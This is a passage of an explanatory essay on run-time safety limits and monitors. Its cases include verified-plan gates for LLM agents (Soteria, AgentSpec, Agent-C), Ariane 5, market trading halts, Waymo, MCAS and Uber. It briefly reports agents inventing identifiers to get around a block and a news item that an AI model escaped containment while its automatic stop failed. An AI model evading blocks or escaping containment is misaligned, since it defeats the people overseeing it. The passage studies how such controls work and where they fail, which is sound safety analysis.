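They wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. They also designed each gate to let a call through if the gate crashes. That avoids false alarms, but a gate meant to prevent serious harm would need to block the call.

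### Checking a plan before the first action

A gate that checks one tool call at a time might not intervene until the agent has taken steps it cannot undo. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by having the model write a plan first. The plan is a small program that lists the tool calls and the conditions for each one. Dafny, an automated verifier, then checks that every path through the plan gives the tools valid inputs, never gets stuck and obeys the company's rules.

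Suppose a plan looks up a reservation, checks that the customer booked it within the past 24 hours and cancels it. Company policy also requires the agent to check that the passenger has not taken any of the flights. The verifier reports the missing check, and the model repairs the plan. The model may retry up to eight times.

While the agent works, a monitor compares each proposed call with the rules and the record of earlier calls. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the remaining steps of the plan. The monitor also works when the agent departs from the plan or the verifier could not confirm the whole plan.

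The plan helps enforce rules about what must happen later. One rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A gate can't enforce this at the moment it allows the write, but the verifier can require every successful path to include the read. Soteria also checks for unfinished duties when the task ends.

He, Desai and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks came from the airline and shop sections of τ²-bench and from Toolathlon, a set of long tasks with files and documents. The team compared Soteria with a model judge called NeMo Guardrails, with AgentSpec, and with Agent Behavioral Contracts, which checks conditions on the agent's behaviour as it runs. The table gives averages over the four models, and "clean" means without a violation.

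| Protection | Airline: clean runs (%) | Airline: clean successes (%) | Shop: clean runs (%) | Shop: clean successes (%) | Toolathlon: clean runs (%) | Toolathlon: clean successes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 36.0 | 88.2 | 33.1 | 51.2 | 5.2 |
| Model judge | 70.0 | 37.5 | 89.0 | 27.2 | 72.7 | 2.3 |
| AgentSpec | 77.0 | 42.0 | 88.8 | 29.8 | 64.0 | 2.9 |
| Behavioral Contracts | 70.0 | 36.5 | 89.1 | 28.1 | 68.0 | 2.3 |
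| Soteria | 100 | 70.0 | 100 | 56.8 | 100 | 14.0 |

The perfect record on violations is less surprising given that the monitor blocks calls that break a set of formal rules and the researchers used the same rules to score violations. They also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

The success rates are stronger evidence because the benchmarks define success separately. In the shop, agents without protection completed 39 percent of tasks, including runs with violations. Even if all those runs had been free of violations, the success rate would have been well below Soteria's 57 percent. Much of the improvement there must therefore come from something other than blocking, most likely the plan.

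On the airline tasks, the monitor contributed more. With verified plans and no monitor, Gemini 3 Flash completed 62 percent of the tasks, but only 38 percent cleanly. With the monitor added, it still completed 62 percent, all of them cleanly.

Soteria's rules also reduced the number of tasks completed on Toolathlon. Without protection, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2 percent of tasks, though only 11.6 percent cleanly. With Soteria, it completed 18.6 percent, all cleanly.

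Soteria is expensive in conversations because it has to write a new plan at each turn. An airline task with Opus 4.6 cost 80 cents on average with Soteria and 32 cents without protection. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, Soteria cut the cost from 97 to 43 cents. People also spent a few hours per benchmark checking the formal rules that a model had drafted from the written policy, a step where errors can enter.

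### Why the results differ

The three experiments used different checkers. In the study by Sah and colleagues, the model that proposed an action also judged it, so it could make the same mistake twice. Reddy and colleagues' gates looked up the facts in the database. Fixed rules do not always beat a model judge, however. In the Soteria comparison, AgentSpec produced more clean runs than the judge on the airline tasks, about as many on the shop tasks and fewer on Toolathlon. A check works well when it has access to the fact that decides the case, which is easier to arrange when that fact is a ticket's fare class than when the agent is working on a long document task.

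The agents also received different kinds of help after a block. Sah and colleagues' checker returned a criticism, the airline gates returned a specific reason, and Soteria supplied the remaining steps of a plan. More specific help plausibly leads to better recovery, but none of the experiments isolates this effect. Reddy and colleagues, for example, did not test their gates with an uninformative rejection message.

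Another system, Agent-C, goes further by steering the model towards a permitted call while the model is writing it. Dantas and colleagues report that this raised the share of GPT-5's runs that followed the rules from 83.7 to 100 percent, and task success from 66.1 to 70.6 percent.

A gate also adds less when the tools already enforce the rules. The shop's tools in τ²-bench reject many forbidden requests. When Reddy and colleagues added gates there, success went from 40 to 37 of 64 runs, a difference that could be chance. They traced most of the drop to a bug that blocked corrected requests the tool would have accepted. Similarly, in the Soteria table, nearly nine in ten shop runs were clean without protection, and the three simpler systems barely changed that share but lowered the success rate.

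The choice of tasks affects the result too. Reddy and colleagues' gates raised success by 30 percentage points on eight airline tasks chosen because they often led to violations. That was more than twice the gain on the full set.

### How certain the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues call run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but they found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. They rated the evidence for nine main claims in the field using GRADE, a system from medicine. Seven claims received the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. The other two were rated "Moderate", but would drop to "Low" under GRADE's usual, stricter starting point for observational studies.

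Two of the claims rated Very Low are that run-time enforcement can achieve full compliance in closed settings and that it reduces the rate of safe success. The first rests on AgentSpec and Agent-C. The second rests only on the study by Sah and colleagues, but safe success in that study stayed the same or rose when the researchers added a checker. Dantas and colleagues suggest that agents invent identifiers to get around a block, but the "John Doe" search happened in an episode where nothing had blocked the agent.

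One person selected the studies for the review, and three of its authors later checked for omissions and found 11 relevant papers that it had missed. The main search ended in May 2026, before Reddy and colleagues and the Soteria team published their results. Those results are more encouraging, but they don't independently confirm each other because both rely heavily on the same 50 airline tasks.

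## What happens when conditions leave the range the limits were designed for?

A run-time limit rests on a model of the surroundings. The rule for the vehicle approaching a wall, v² ≤ 2d, assumes a floor on which the brakes can take 1 metre per second off the speed every second. If the brakes can slow the vehicle at a rate b, it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, and the rule becomes

v² ≤ 2·b·d.

Suppose spilled oil reduces b from 1 to 0.5. As with the weaker brakes earlier, the top safe speed at 8 metres from the wall drops from 4 metres per second to about 2.83. A regulator that still uses b = 1 approves every speed up to 4. The table shows what happens if the vehicle then brakes as hard as it can.

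| Speed at 8 m (m/s) | Old rule | Distance needed on a dry floor (m) | Distance needed on the oily floor (m) | Result on the oily floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | approves | 3.1 | 6.3 | stops in time |
| 3.0 | approves | 4.5 | 9.0 | hits the wall at 1.0 m/s |
| 3.5 | approves | 6.1 | 12.3 | hits the wall at 2.1 m/s |
| 4.0 | approves | 8.0 | 16.0 | hits the wall at 2.8 m/s |

At every distance, the fastest 29 percent of the speeds that the old rule allows now make a crash certain, even though the sensors are accurate, the arithmetic is correct and the brakes respond at once. Regulators can also fail on the floor they were built for, but that is a separate problem.

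### The conditions behind a limit

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions for which engineers designed a system and its regulator. For the vehicle, it might include a dry, level floor, a load below a certain weight and a stationary wall. The vehicle can leave this domain even if its speed and distance from the wall stay the same. A monitor that measures only those two quantities therefore cannot detect the oil.

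Brat and Pai recommend that developers check the domain separately for the monitor and the fallback, since the two can differ. For example, a laser that measures distance works as well over oil as over dry concrete, but brakes do not. They also ask for the monitor to be independent, which matters here because one change in conditions can disable both the system and its protection. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*.

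Writing these assumptions down helps. Zheng and colleagues propose that each learned component come with a specification that lists the sensor quality, delays and surroundings it depends on. An engineer could then compare the list with the new conditions before reusing the component elsewhere. The Ariane 5 engineers had no such list for one of the rocket's most important parts.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Inquiry Board's official report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the accident to a navigation unit that was practically the same as the one on Ariane 4.

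The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One supplied the main computer with data, and the other ran alongside as a spare. If the software in a unit hit an unexpected error, the unit reported a failure and shut down, and the main computer switched to the other one. The failure unfolded as follows:

1. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which can hold whole numbers only up to 32,767.
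2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in its flight, so the number became too large for the format.
3. The error shut down the spare unit. In the next 72-millisecond cycle, the same error shut down the active one.
4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. The air tore the boosters loose, and the self-destruct system fired.

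The calculation that failed aligned the unit on the launch pad and had no purpose after lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an old requirement from Ariane 4, where this let the crew restart an interrupted countdown quickly. They had used the feature once, in 1989.

The engineers had looked for this type of error and found seven variables that could cause one. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the unit's computer below 80 percent of its capacity. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no sign that anyone had checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's flight path, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. A ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault.

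Shutting down is a sensible response to a random hardware fault, because the spare is unlikely to break on the same flight. But this error came from the flight path, which was the same for both units, so the spare was certain to fail too. The Board points out that the rocket switched off two healthy units. By Ashby's law of requisite variety, a unit with one response to every error had too few responses. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* recommends that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best estimate, because even a rough idea of the rocket's orientation would have been more useful than none.

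### A day with 1,278 trading halts

Since 2013, US stock exchanges have run a regulator on individual share prices, which Moise and Flaherty (2017) describe in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*. A computer calculates a reference price, usually the average over the past five minutes, and sets a band around it. Trades outside the band are forbidden. For large companies the band is usually 5 percent, so with a reference price of $100, the share can trade between $95 and $105. If the market stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes and then reopens with an auction.

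These limits suit a sudden jump in one share's price while the rest of the market trades normally. On 24 August 2015, prices plunged across the whole market when trading opened. *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) reports 1,278 halts that day, compared with 39 on a typical day. Of these, 1,061 affected exchange-traded products, mainly funds that hold a basket of investments and trade like a single share.

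More than 60 percent of the halts stopped prices that were rising. The band is twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day, so a fund could fall from $100 to $90 without leaving it. At 9:45 the band narrowed to 5 percent. With a reference price of $90, the fund could then climb only to $94.50 before it risked a halt, so it had to recover in several steps.

The halts also deprived traders of information. Traders usually estimate a fund's value from the current prices of the shares it holds, and they limit their risk by trading related shares. When trading in those shares halted, they could do neither, so many reduced their offers to buy and sell. Each large order then moved prices further, which could trigger more halts. On one exchange, 79 securities each halted at least five times. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the halts "impeded the ability of security prices to quickly rebound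 and normalize".

Their paper comes from the New York Stock Exchange, which had its own problems to explain. At 9:40 that morning, ten minutes after the official opening, 46 percent of its securities had not started trading. Other evidence makes it less likely that the halts started the trouble. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* found that the trading pauses in exchange-traded funds resulted from a surge in trading together with a drop in the number of offers.

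*Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), a memo from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees US markets, compares three funds that track the S&P 500 index. Trading in one fund was halted twice, and between the halts the gap between its buying and selling prices rose to more than 250 times the average. In the other two, the gap was about six times its usual size. This fits the view that halts did harm but does not prove it, because funds already in difficulty are also more likely to be halted.

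### Waymo's robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it has made the safest choice. The company introduced these requests when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up and cars waited in the street.

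SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled during the December power outage in San Francisco. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. One car can stop several times, so the number of cars may have been lower. People had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars manually.

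The cars also obstructed emergency crews. In Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative refers to a "small number of instances". SFCTA counts at least three cars, which delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. Such cars generally stop and ask for help when unsure. Koopman thought management had failed, because Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service earlier.

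### One stopped car and a thousand

Designers often choose stopping as the fallback because a stationary machine can do little damage. Stopping is usually the right choice for a single car on a quiet street, but for a fleet it depends on how many cars stop together.

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, and each needs a minute of remote help every 500 minutes. If the requests are independent, about two cars need help at any moment, and ten remote workers can answer almost at once. If a power cut makes 300 cars request help in the same minute, each following a rule that is reasonable for one car, the ten workers need 30 minutes to help them all. Cars stuck behind the first 300 may also request help, which makes the queue longer.

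In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the company's software treats each car as independent. Smith also argues that the standard definition of a safe end state for an automated car should have a minimum requirement, and that a car should not meet it by simply pausing in an active lane, where a human driver would not.

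A regulator for the fleet would have to measure something that no single car's monitor can, such as the number of cars stopped in a district. It might stop new trips once that number passes 20, for example, and send the nearest cars to parking places while the streets are still clear. The trading halts need a similar limit because pausing hundreds of shares leaves the rest of the market without prices, even though pausing one does little harm. Wilson and colleagues list a circuit breaker based on the number of halted securities as an idea for further study.

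### Cars that should have stopped

Waymo's next major problem was the opposite error, in which its cars kept going when they should have stopped. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November 2026. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a second incident, in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

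From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways. It cited repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo said the incidents near the Route 101 site involved no collisions or injuries.

Waymo's cars stopped too readily in the power cut and kept going on the freeway when they should have stopped. A single setting for caution cannot solve both problems, so the cars need to recognise which unusual situation they are in. If Waymo made them stop whenever a road looked unusual, they would block more streets in the next power cut, but if it made them more decisive, they might drive into more work sites.

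### Can a monitor recognise unfamiliar conditions?

One remedy is a detector, like the fourth monitor in the Collins runway demonstration, that compares each new input with the data engineers used to develop the system. In the simplest version, the engineers calculate the average and standard deviation of some property of the training images, such as brightness. The detector then flags any image whose value is more than three standard deviations from the average.

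If brightness follows a bell curve, this rule flags about 0.27 percent of ordinary images, so a camera that takes ten images a second would produce a false alarm about every 37 seconds. The detector could wait for several flagged images in a row, but the vehicle would travel further in the meantime. At 4 metres per second, a one-second wait would use up half of the 8 metres in the wall example.

The detector can also miss a dangerous change or flag a harmless one. An oily floor may look almost the same as a dry one, so the image lies well within the normal range. A red carpet might look unlike anything in the training data and still give excellent grip. These errors happen because the detector measures how unusual an input is, which is a rough guide to how dangerous the situation is.

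In Tsai and Hariri's simulated driving missions, neither the Simplex regulator nor an open-source collision-avoidance method detected faults such as skipped checkpoints, although the collision-avoidance method intervened about 50 times per run. Even the best monitor, which had explicit rules about those faults, missed about four in ten. Detecting conditions that nobody has described is harder, and these tests did not include a detector for them.

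Detection alone would not have prevented the accidents above. The Ariane software detected that a number was too large, then shut down the unit. In the power cut, the cars' software requested help because it was uncertain, and the cars then waited in the road. On the day of the trading halts, some firms' automated systems probably detected prices unlike any they had processed before. Wilson and colleagues think these systems treated the prices as data errors and switched off. The prices were real, and the market lost traders when they were most needed.

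A component that reports "unknown", as Zheng and colleagues propose, avoids passing on a confident mistake. But someone still has to decide what the vehicle should do next, and check whether that response would be safe if every vehicle made it at the same time.

### What a wider margin costs

A designer who cannot detect the oil could set the limit as if it were always there. Such a limit is *robust*, meaning that it holds for the worst conditions in a chosen range. With b fixed at 0.5, the vehicle never exceeds 2.83 metres per second at a distance of 8 metres. It is safe on both floors, but on the dry one it moves 29 percent more slowly than it needs to.

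The range still ends somewhere. On ice, b might be only 0.1, and the top safe speed at 8 metres would be about 1.26 metres per second. To cover ice, the designer would have to give up more than two thirds of the dry-floor speed on every trip, perhaps for a condition that occurs once a year. If the designer leaves ice out of the range, the vehicle will hit the wall when the floor freezes.

A margin also protects only against the errors its designer anticipated. The Ariane engineers believed they had a large margin, but it was based on Ariane 4's flight path, and Ariane 5 flew a different one.

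In the wall example, caution always means a lower speed. Price limits have no such safe direction, because a tight limit stops genuine price changes and a loose one lets mistakes through. After the 2015 halts, the electronic exchange NYSE Arca judged that its limits on reopening prices had been "too narrow". Its proposal, in the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2015), raised them as follows:

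| Last price of the security | Limit on 24 August 2015 (%) | Proposed limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 5 | 10 |
| Above $25 and up to $50 | 2 | 5 |
| Above $50 | 1 | 3 |

For a fund that last traded at $40, the permitted range for reopening grew from $39.20–$40.80 to $38–$42. The fund could recover faster after a real shock, but a mistaken order could also move its price by $2 instead of 80 cents.

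### Limits that adjust during operation

An *adaptive* limit changes with measurements taken during operation. The vehicle could test its brakes on the way to the wall. Suppose it is 20 metres away, moving at 4 metres per second, and brakes for half a second. On a dry floor it would slow to 3.5 metres per second, but on the oily floor only to 3.75. From the difference, the regulator can calculate that b is 0.5.

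The test has to detect the oil before the regulator first needs the brakes. At 4 metres per second on the oily floor, the vehicle has to start braking 16 metres from the wall, but the old rule starts at 8 metres, which is too late to stop.

The test also has to last long enough. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.1 metres per second, the drop in speed could be from 0.05 to 0.45, so b could be from 0.1 to 0.9. A two-second test reduces the speed by 1 metre per second, with the same possible error of 0.2, and narrows b to between 0.4 and 0.6. The vehicle is then 13 metres from the wall and moving at 3 metres per second. Even if b is only 0.4, the top safe speed there is 3.2, so the vehicle can still stop. This method combines both remedies, since the regulator measures the floor and then assumes the lowest b that the measurement allows. It still fails if the oil lies only on the last few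 metres.

NYSE Arca's later rule, set out under the same title in the Federal Register (2016), adjusts the price limits in response to market pressure. Suppose a share pauses because heavy selling has pushed it to the bottom of its $95–$105 band. After five minutes, the exchange may reopen it at any price from $90.25 to $105. If sellers still outnumber buyers, or the auction price would fall outside that range, the pause lasts another five minutes and the lower limit drops by $4.75 to $85.50. The upper limit stays at $105 because prices often bounce back.

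The rule gives buyers time to appear and avoids reopening a share only to halt it again minutes later. But if selling pressure persists, the limit keeps falling, and after an hour it would have reached $38. The exchange also proposed to stop traders from asking it to cancel reopening trades as obvious errors, arguing that the gradual process makes such errors unlikely. If that reasoning is wrong, traders would no longer have this second layer of protection.

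Any limit that follows recent measurements can also drift. A share that falls steadily by 1 percent a minute stays about 2.5 percent below its five-minute average. So it never reaches the edge of a 5 percent band around that average, even though it loses a quarter of its value in half an hour. This is partly intended, since the band is meant to catch sudden jumps and a slow fall may reflect real news. The same design would be dangerous in a machine. If a monitor compared a motor's temperature only with its average over the past hour, the motor could slowly overheat without setting off an alarm. Adding a fixed upper limit would prevent that.

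### When people revise the limits

People can recognise that the assumptions behind a limit no longer hold and change the rule, but they are often slow. NYSE Arca filed its wider limits in December 2015, more than three months after the halts, and only as a temporary measure. It proposed the adaptive rule in October 2016. The SEC approved an amended version in its *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change* in January 2017, 17 months after the halts.

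Traders and exchanges had pointed out part of the problem before 24 August. If a share had no opening trade, the system took its first reference price from the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, which could be far from a realistic price. An analysis showed that using the previous day's closing price instead would remove 80 to 90 percent of the needless halts, but the change was not in place that day.

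People also could not step in quickly during the event. Some trading firms had automatic limits on their own risk, as SEC rules require. When prices moved sharply, these limits stopped the firms from making further offers until an employee overrode them by hand. Manual overrides can handle one tripped limit in a morning, but they become a bottleneck when many limits trip in the first half hour, much like Waymo's remote confirmations.

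Waymo changed its rules faster, and within days of the power cut it was sending its cars an update with information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue of confirmation requests. But more cars will cross without anyone confirming the choice, so the update has to correctly identify when a dark signal is safe to pass.

The freeway ban, by contrast, restricts where the cars may operate without changing their software. It took effect six days after the cars entered the Route 101 closure. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that it will stay in force until Waymo corrects the problems. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, and that the California halt was the state's second in 2026. The first halt and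 the corrections that followed it were evidently not enough to prevent another.

Removing freeways from the operational design domain is a crude remedy, but it is easy to enforce. A car can check on a map whether a road is a freeway, which is far simpler than recognising every form a construction site can take. However, the restriction also rules out all the freeway trips that would have gone well.

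## What happens when the regulator itself is wrong?

A regulator can override the primary controller, so a faulty regulator can cause accidents that a machine without one would not have had. It can also fail to act when needed, even in conditions its designers planned for. The Therac-25 overdosed patients after its makers had removed independent protection, but in most of the accidents below the protection was still in place.

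### Sensors that feed a regulator false readings

The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which responded to the aircraft's *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to raise the nose at high angles of attack. When a sensor reported a high angle in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, a control surface at the tail.

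The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS, software that could automatically push the nose down, used only one on each flight. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the left sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one showed about 15. MCAS contributed to that crash too, which killed 157 people.

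Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and correct it within a few seconds. But the false reading also set off a stall warning and corrupted the airspeed and altitude displays on one side of the cockpit. The pilots, who were supposed to be the backup, therefore had to diagnose the fault amid several misleading alarms from the same sensor.

Boeing had also made MCAS stronger during development. One activation could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, up from 0.6 in the original design, and MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it. The Ethiopian crew cut power to the stabiliser's motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but at their high speed they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

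The redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Comparing two sensors doesn't reveal which reading is wrong, but MCAS can stay off in either case because the pilots can fly the aircraft without it.

Comparing sensors does not always catch bad data. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when its flight control computers suddenly pushed the nose down. The computers are designed to do this when the angle of attack is dangerously high, but the real angle was normal. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport safety investigators (ATSB), traces the error to one of three units that supplied flight data.

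The computers compared the three angle readings and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those differed sharply from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This removed isolated false readings, or spikes, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through. The faulty unit produced spikes with this spacing, and the computers treated one as a real change in angle.

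The command to pitch down lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people were seriously injured. Less than three minutes later, the computers pushed the nose down again, though less sharply.

The faulty unit had probably combined the value of one measurement with the label of another. Its self-tests were not designed to detect that error, and it sent the false angles to the computers as valid data. Investigators never established what triggered the fault. The same unit had failed in the same way in 2006, without disturbing the aircraft's flight.

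The A330's protection was far more reliable than MCAS. The ATSB found one such pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, or about 3.6 per 100 million hours. That rate was within the certification limit for a hazardous failure. Airbus still redesigned the software, because it knew which pattern of readings could cause another pitch-down.

### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

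On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car made by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. Times are in seconds from the car's impact with the pedestrian:

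| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The human driver hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The driverless car stops tracking the pedestrian reliably |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car begins to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because the pedestrian's body resists the car's movement |
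| 5.8 | The car detects the wheel slip as a fault and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. The software did not recognise that a person was under the car, and it cut the manoeuvre short only because a check on the car's ability to move detected wheel slip. Without that check, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

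Cruise explains that the car classified the impact as coming from the side, so the fallback pulled it over, as programmed. A frontal impact would have called for an emergency stop. An error in the map also contributed to the move, which was unnecessary because the car was already in the outermost lane.

Engineers call the intended end of such a manoeuvre a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable, stopped state, which may not be the least dangerous one available. In this case, the least dangerous option was for the car to stay where it had first stopped. A camera on its left side showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as a person's.

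Remote workers could not prevent the injury either, because the car was already moving again when they connected, within five seconds of the impact. Koopman argues that a car should wait for remote help after a collision, and suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to move off quickly because earlier ones had drawn criticism for blocking traffic. Cars in the Waymo power cut had the opposite problem and waited too long. But collisions are far rarer than dark traffic lights, so a rule that applies only after a collision should cause few delays, though it could still create a queue after an earthquake or a large pile-up.

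Cruise says the first impact was unavoidable. According to Koopman, the technical investigation found that the car could have avoided it by braking as soon as the pedestrian entered its lane. Koopman also faults the software for continuing to speed up after the first collision, although the car's camera had recorded the impact in the next lane.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), the US road safety regulator's summary of its closed investigation, reports that Cruise said the new version would have kept the car stationary. Cruise had by then stopped operating, so it never tested that claim at scale with its driverless cars.

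### A monitor that crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches Windows computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, where it can observe other programs and they can't easily disable it. This helps it meet Anderson's conditions that a check be tamper-proof and always invoked, but an error there can stop the whole computer.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out an update to the rules that Falcon uses to recognise attacks. One rule referred to 21 pieces of input, but the program that evaluated it supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the twenty-first, it accessed memory outside the list of inputs and crashed Windows.

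CrowdStrike's checks had missed the mismatch. Earlier rules accepted any value for the last input, so the program never needed to read it. The software that validated new rules assumed all 21 inputs would be present. The company had tested the program and the format of the rules, but not this combination.

CrowdStrike withdrew its July 2024 security update after 78 minutes. By then, the update had crashed about 8.5 million computers by Microsoft's estimate, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks. Many of the computers crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction. Staff had to start them in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file by hand.

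A gradual release would have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1 percent of the 8.5 million computers it crashed and waited an hour, it could have crashed only about 85,000. The other 99 percent would have gone without the new rule for an hour, which could matter if an attack were already spreading. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases and gave customers more control over them. It also added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list.

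### Protection switched off to prevent needless braking

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system, with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

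The software identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking. The pause was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. After that second, the software calculated that even full braking could not prevent the collision. Uber had designed it to only slow the car gradually and sound an alert in such cases.

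The car was travelling at about 43 mph when the pause began, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 17 mph, but the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. A regulator that cannot prevent an accident can still make it less severe, but Uber's rule eliminated most of that benefit.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber turned off whenever its driving system was in control. The two systems' radars could interfere, and Uber wanted to prevent conflicting commands. In Volvo's own later simulations of 20 versions of the crash with its system on, the car avoided the collision in 17 and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph in the other three.

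That left the operator as the last safeguard. She had been looking at her phone and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the impact. The Safety Board named her inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. Uber later removed the one-second pause and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

Uber had reason to limit sudden braking, which can cause a rear-end collision. When dangerous events are rare, as in the base-rate example, even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Auto GCAS, the fighter aircraft's ground-collision avoidance system, dealt with the same problem by waiting until a recovery was almost too late and then using its full strength. Uber's software also waited, but if a crash was certain by then, it could not brake hard.

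### An alarm that stopped nothing

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop did not halt the run, and people ended it about two and a half hours later.

A monitor's detection rate overstates the protection it provides if the stop mechanism it triggers is unreliable. Suppose a monitor detects 99 percent of violations and the stop mechanism works 95 percent of the time. Together they stop about 94 percent of violations (0.99 × 0.95). The remaining 6 percent is about six times the monitor's miss rate, and a perfect monitor would reduce it only to 5 percent.

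A broken stop mechanism may show no symptoms until someone needs it, so the chance that it works depends on how often people test it. Suppose it breaks once every ten years on average. With yearly tests, a break goes unnoticed for about six months, so the mechanism is out of order about 5 percent of the time. With monthly tests, this falls to about 0.4 percent. The test has to trigger the stop itself, since testing only the alarm would not reveal the fault.

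### Why independence matters so much

Suppose a system fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and its monitor misses one failure in 100. If the two fail independently, a dangerous failure gets through once in

1,000 × 100 = 100,000 hours.

Now suppose that 10 percent of the system's failures also blind the monitor, perhaps because both use the same camera. All of those failures get through, along with 1 percent of the others:

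0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109.

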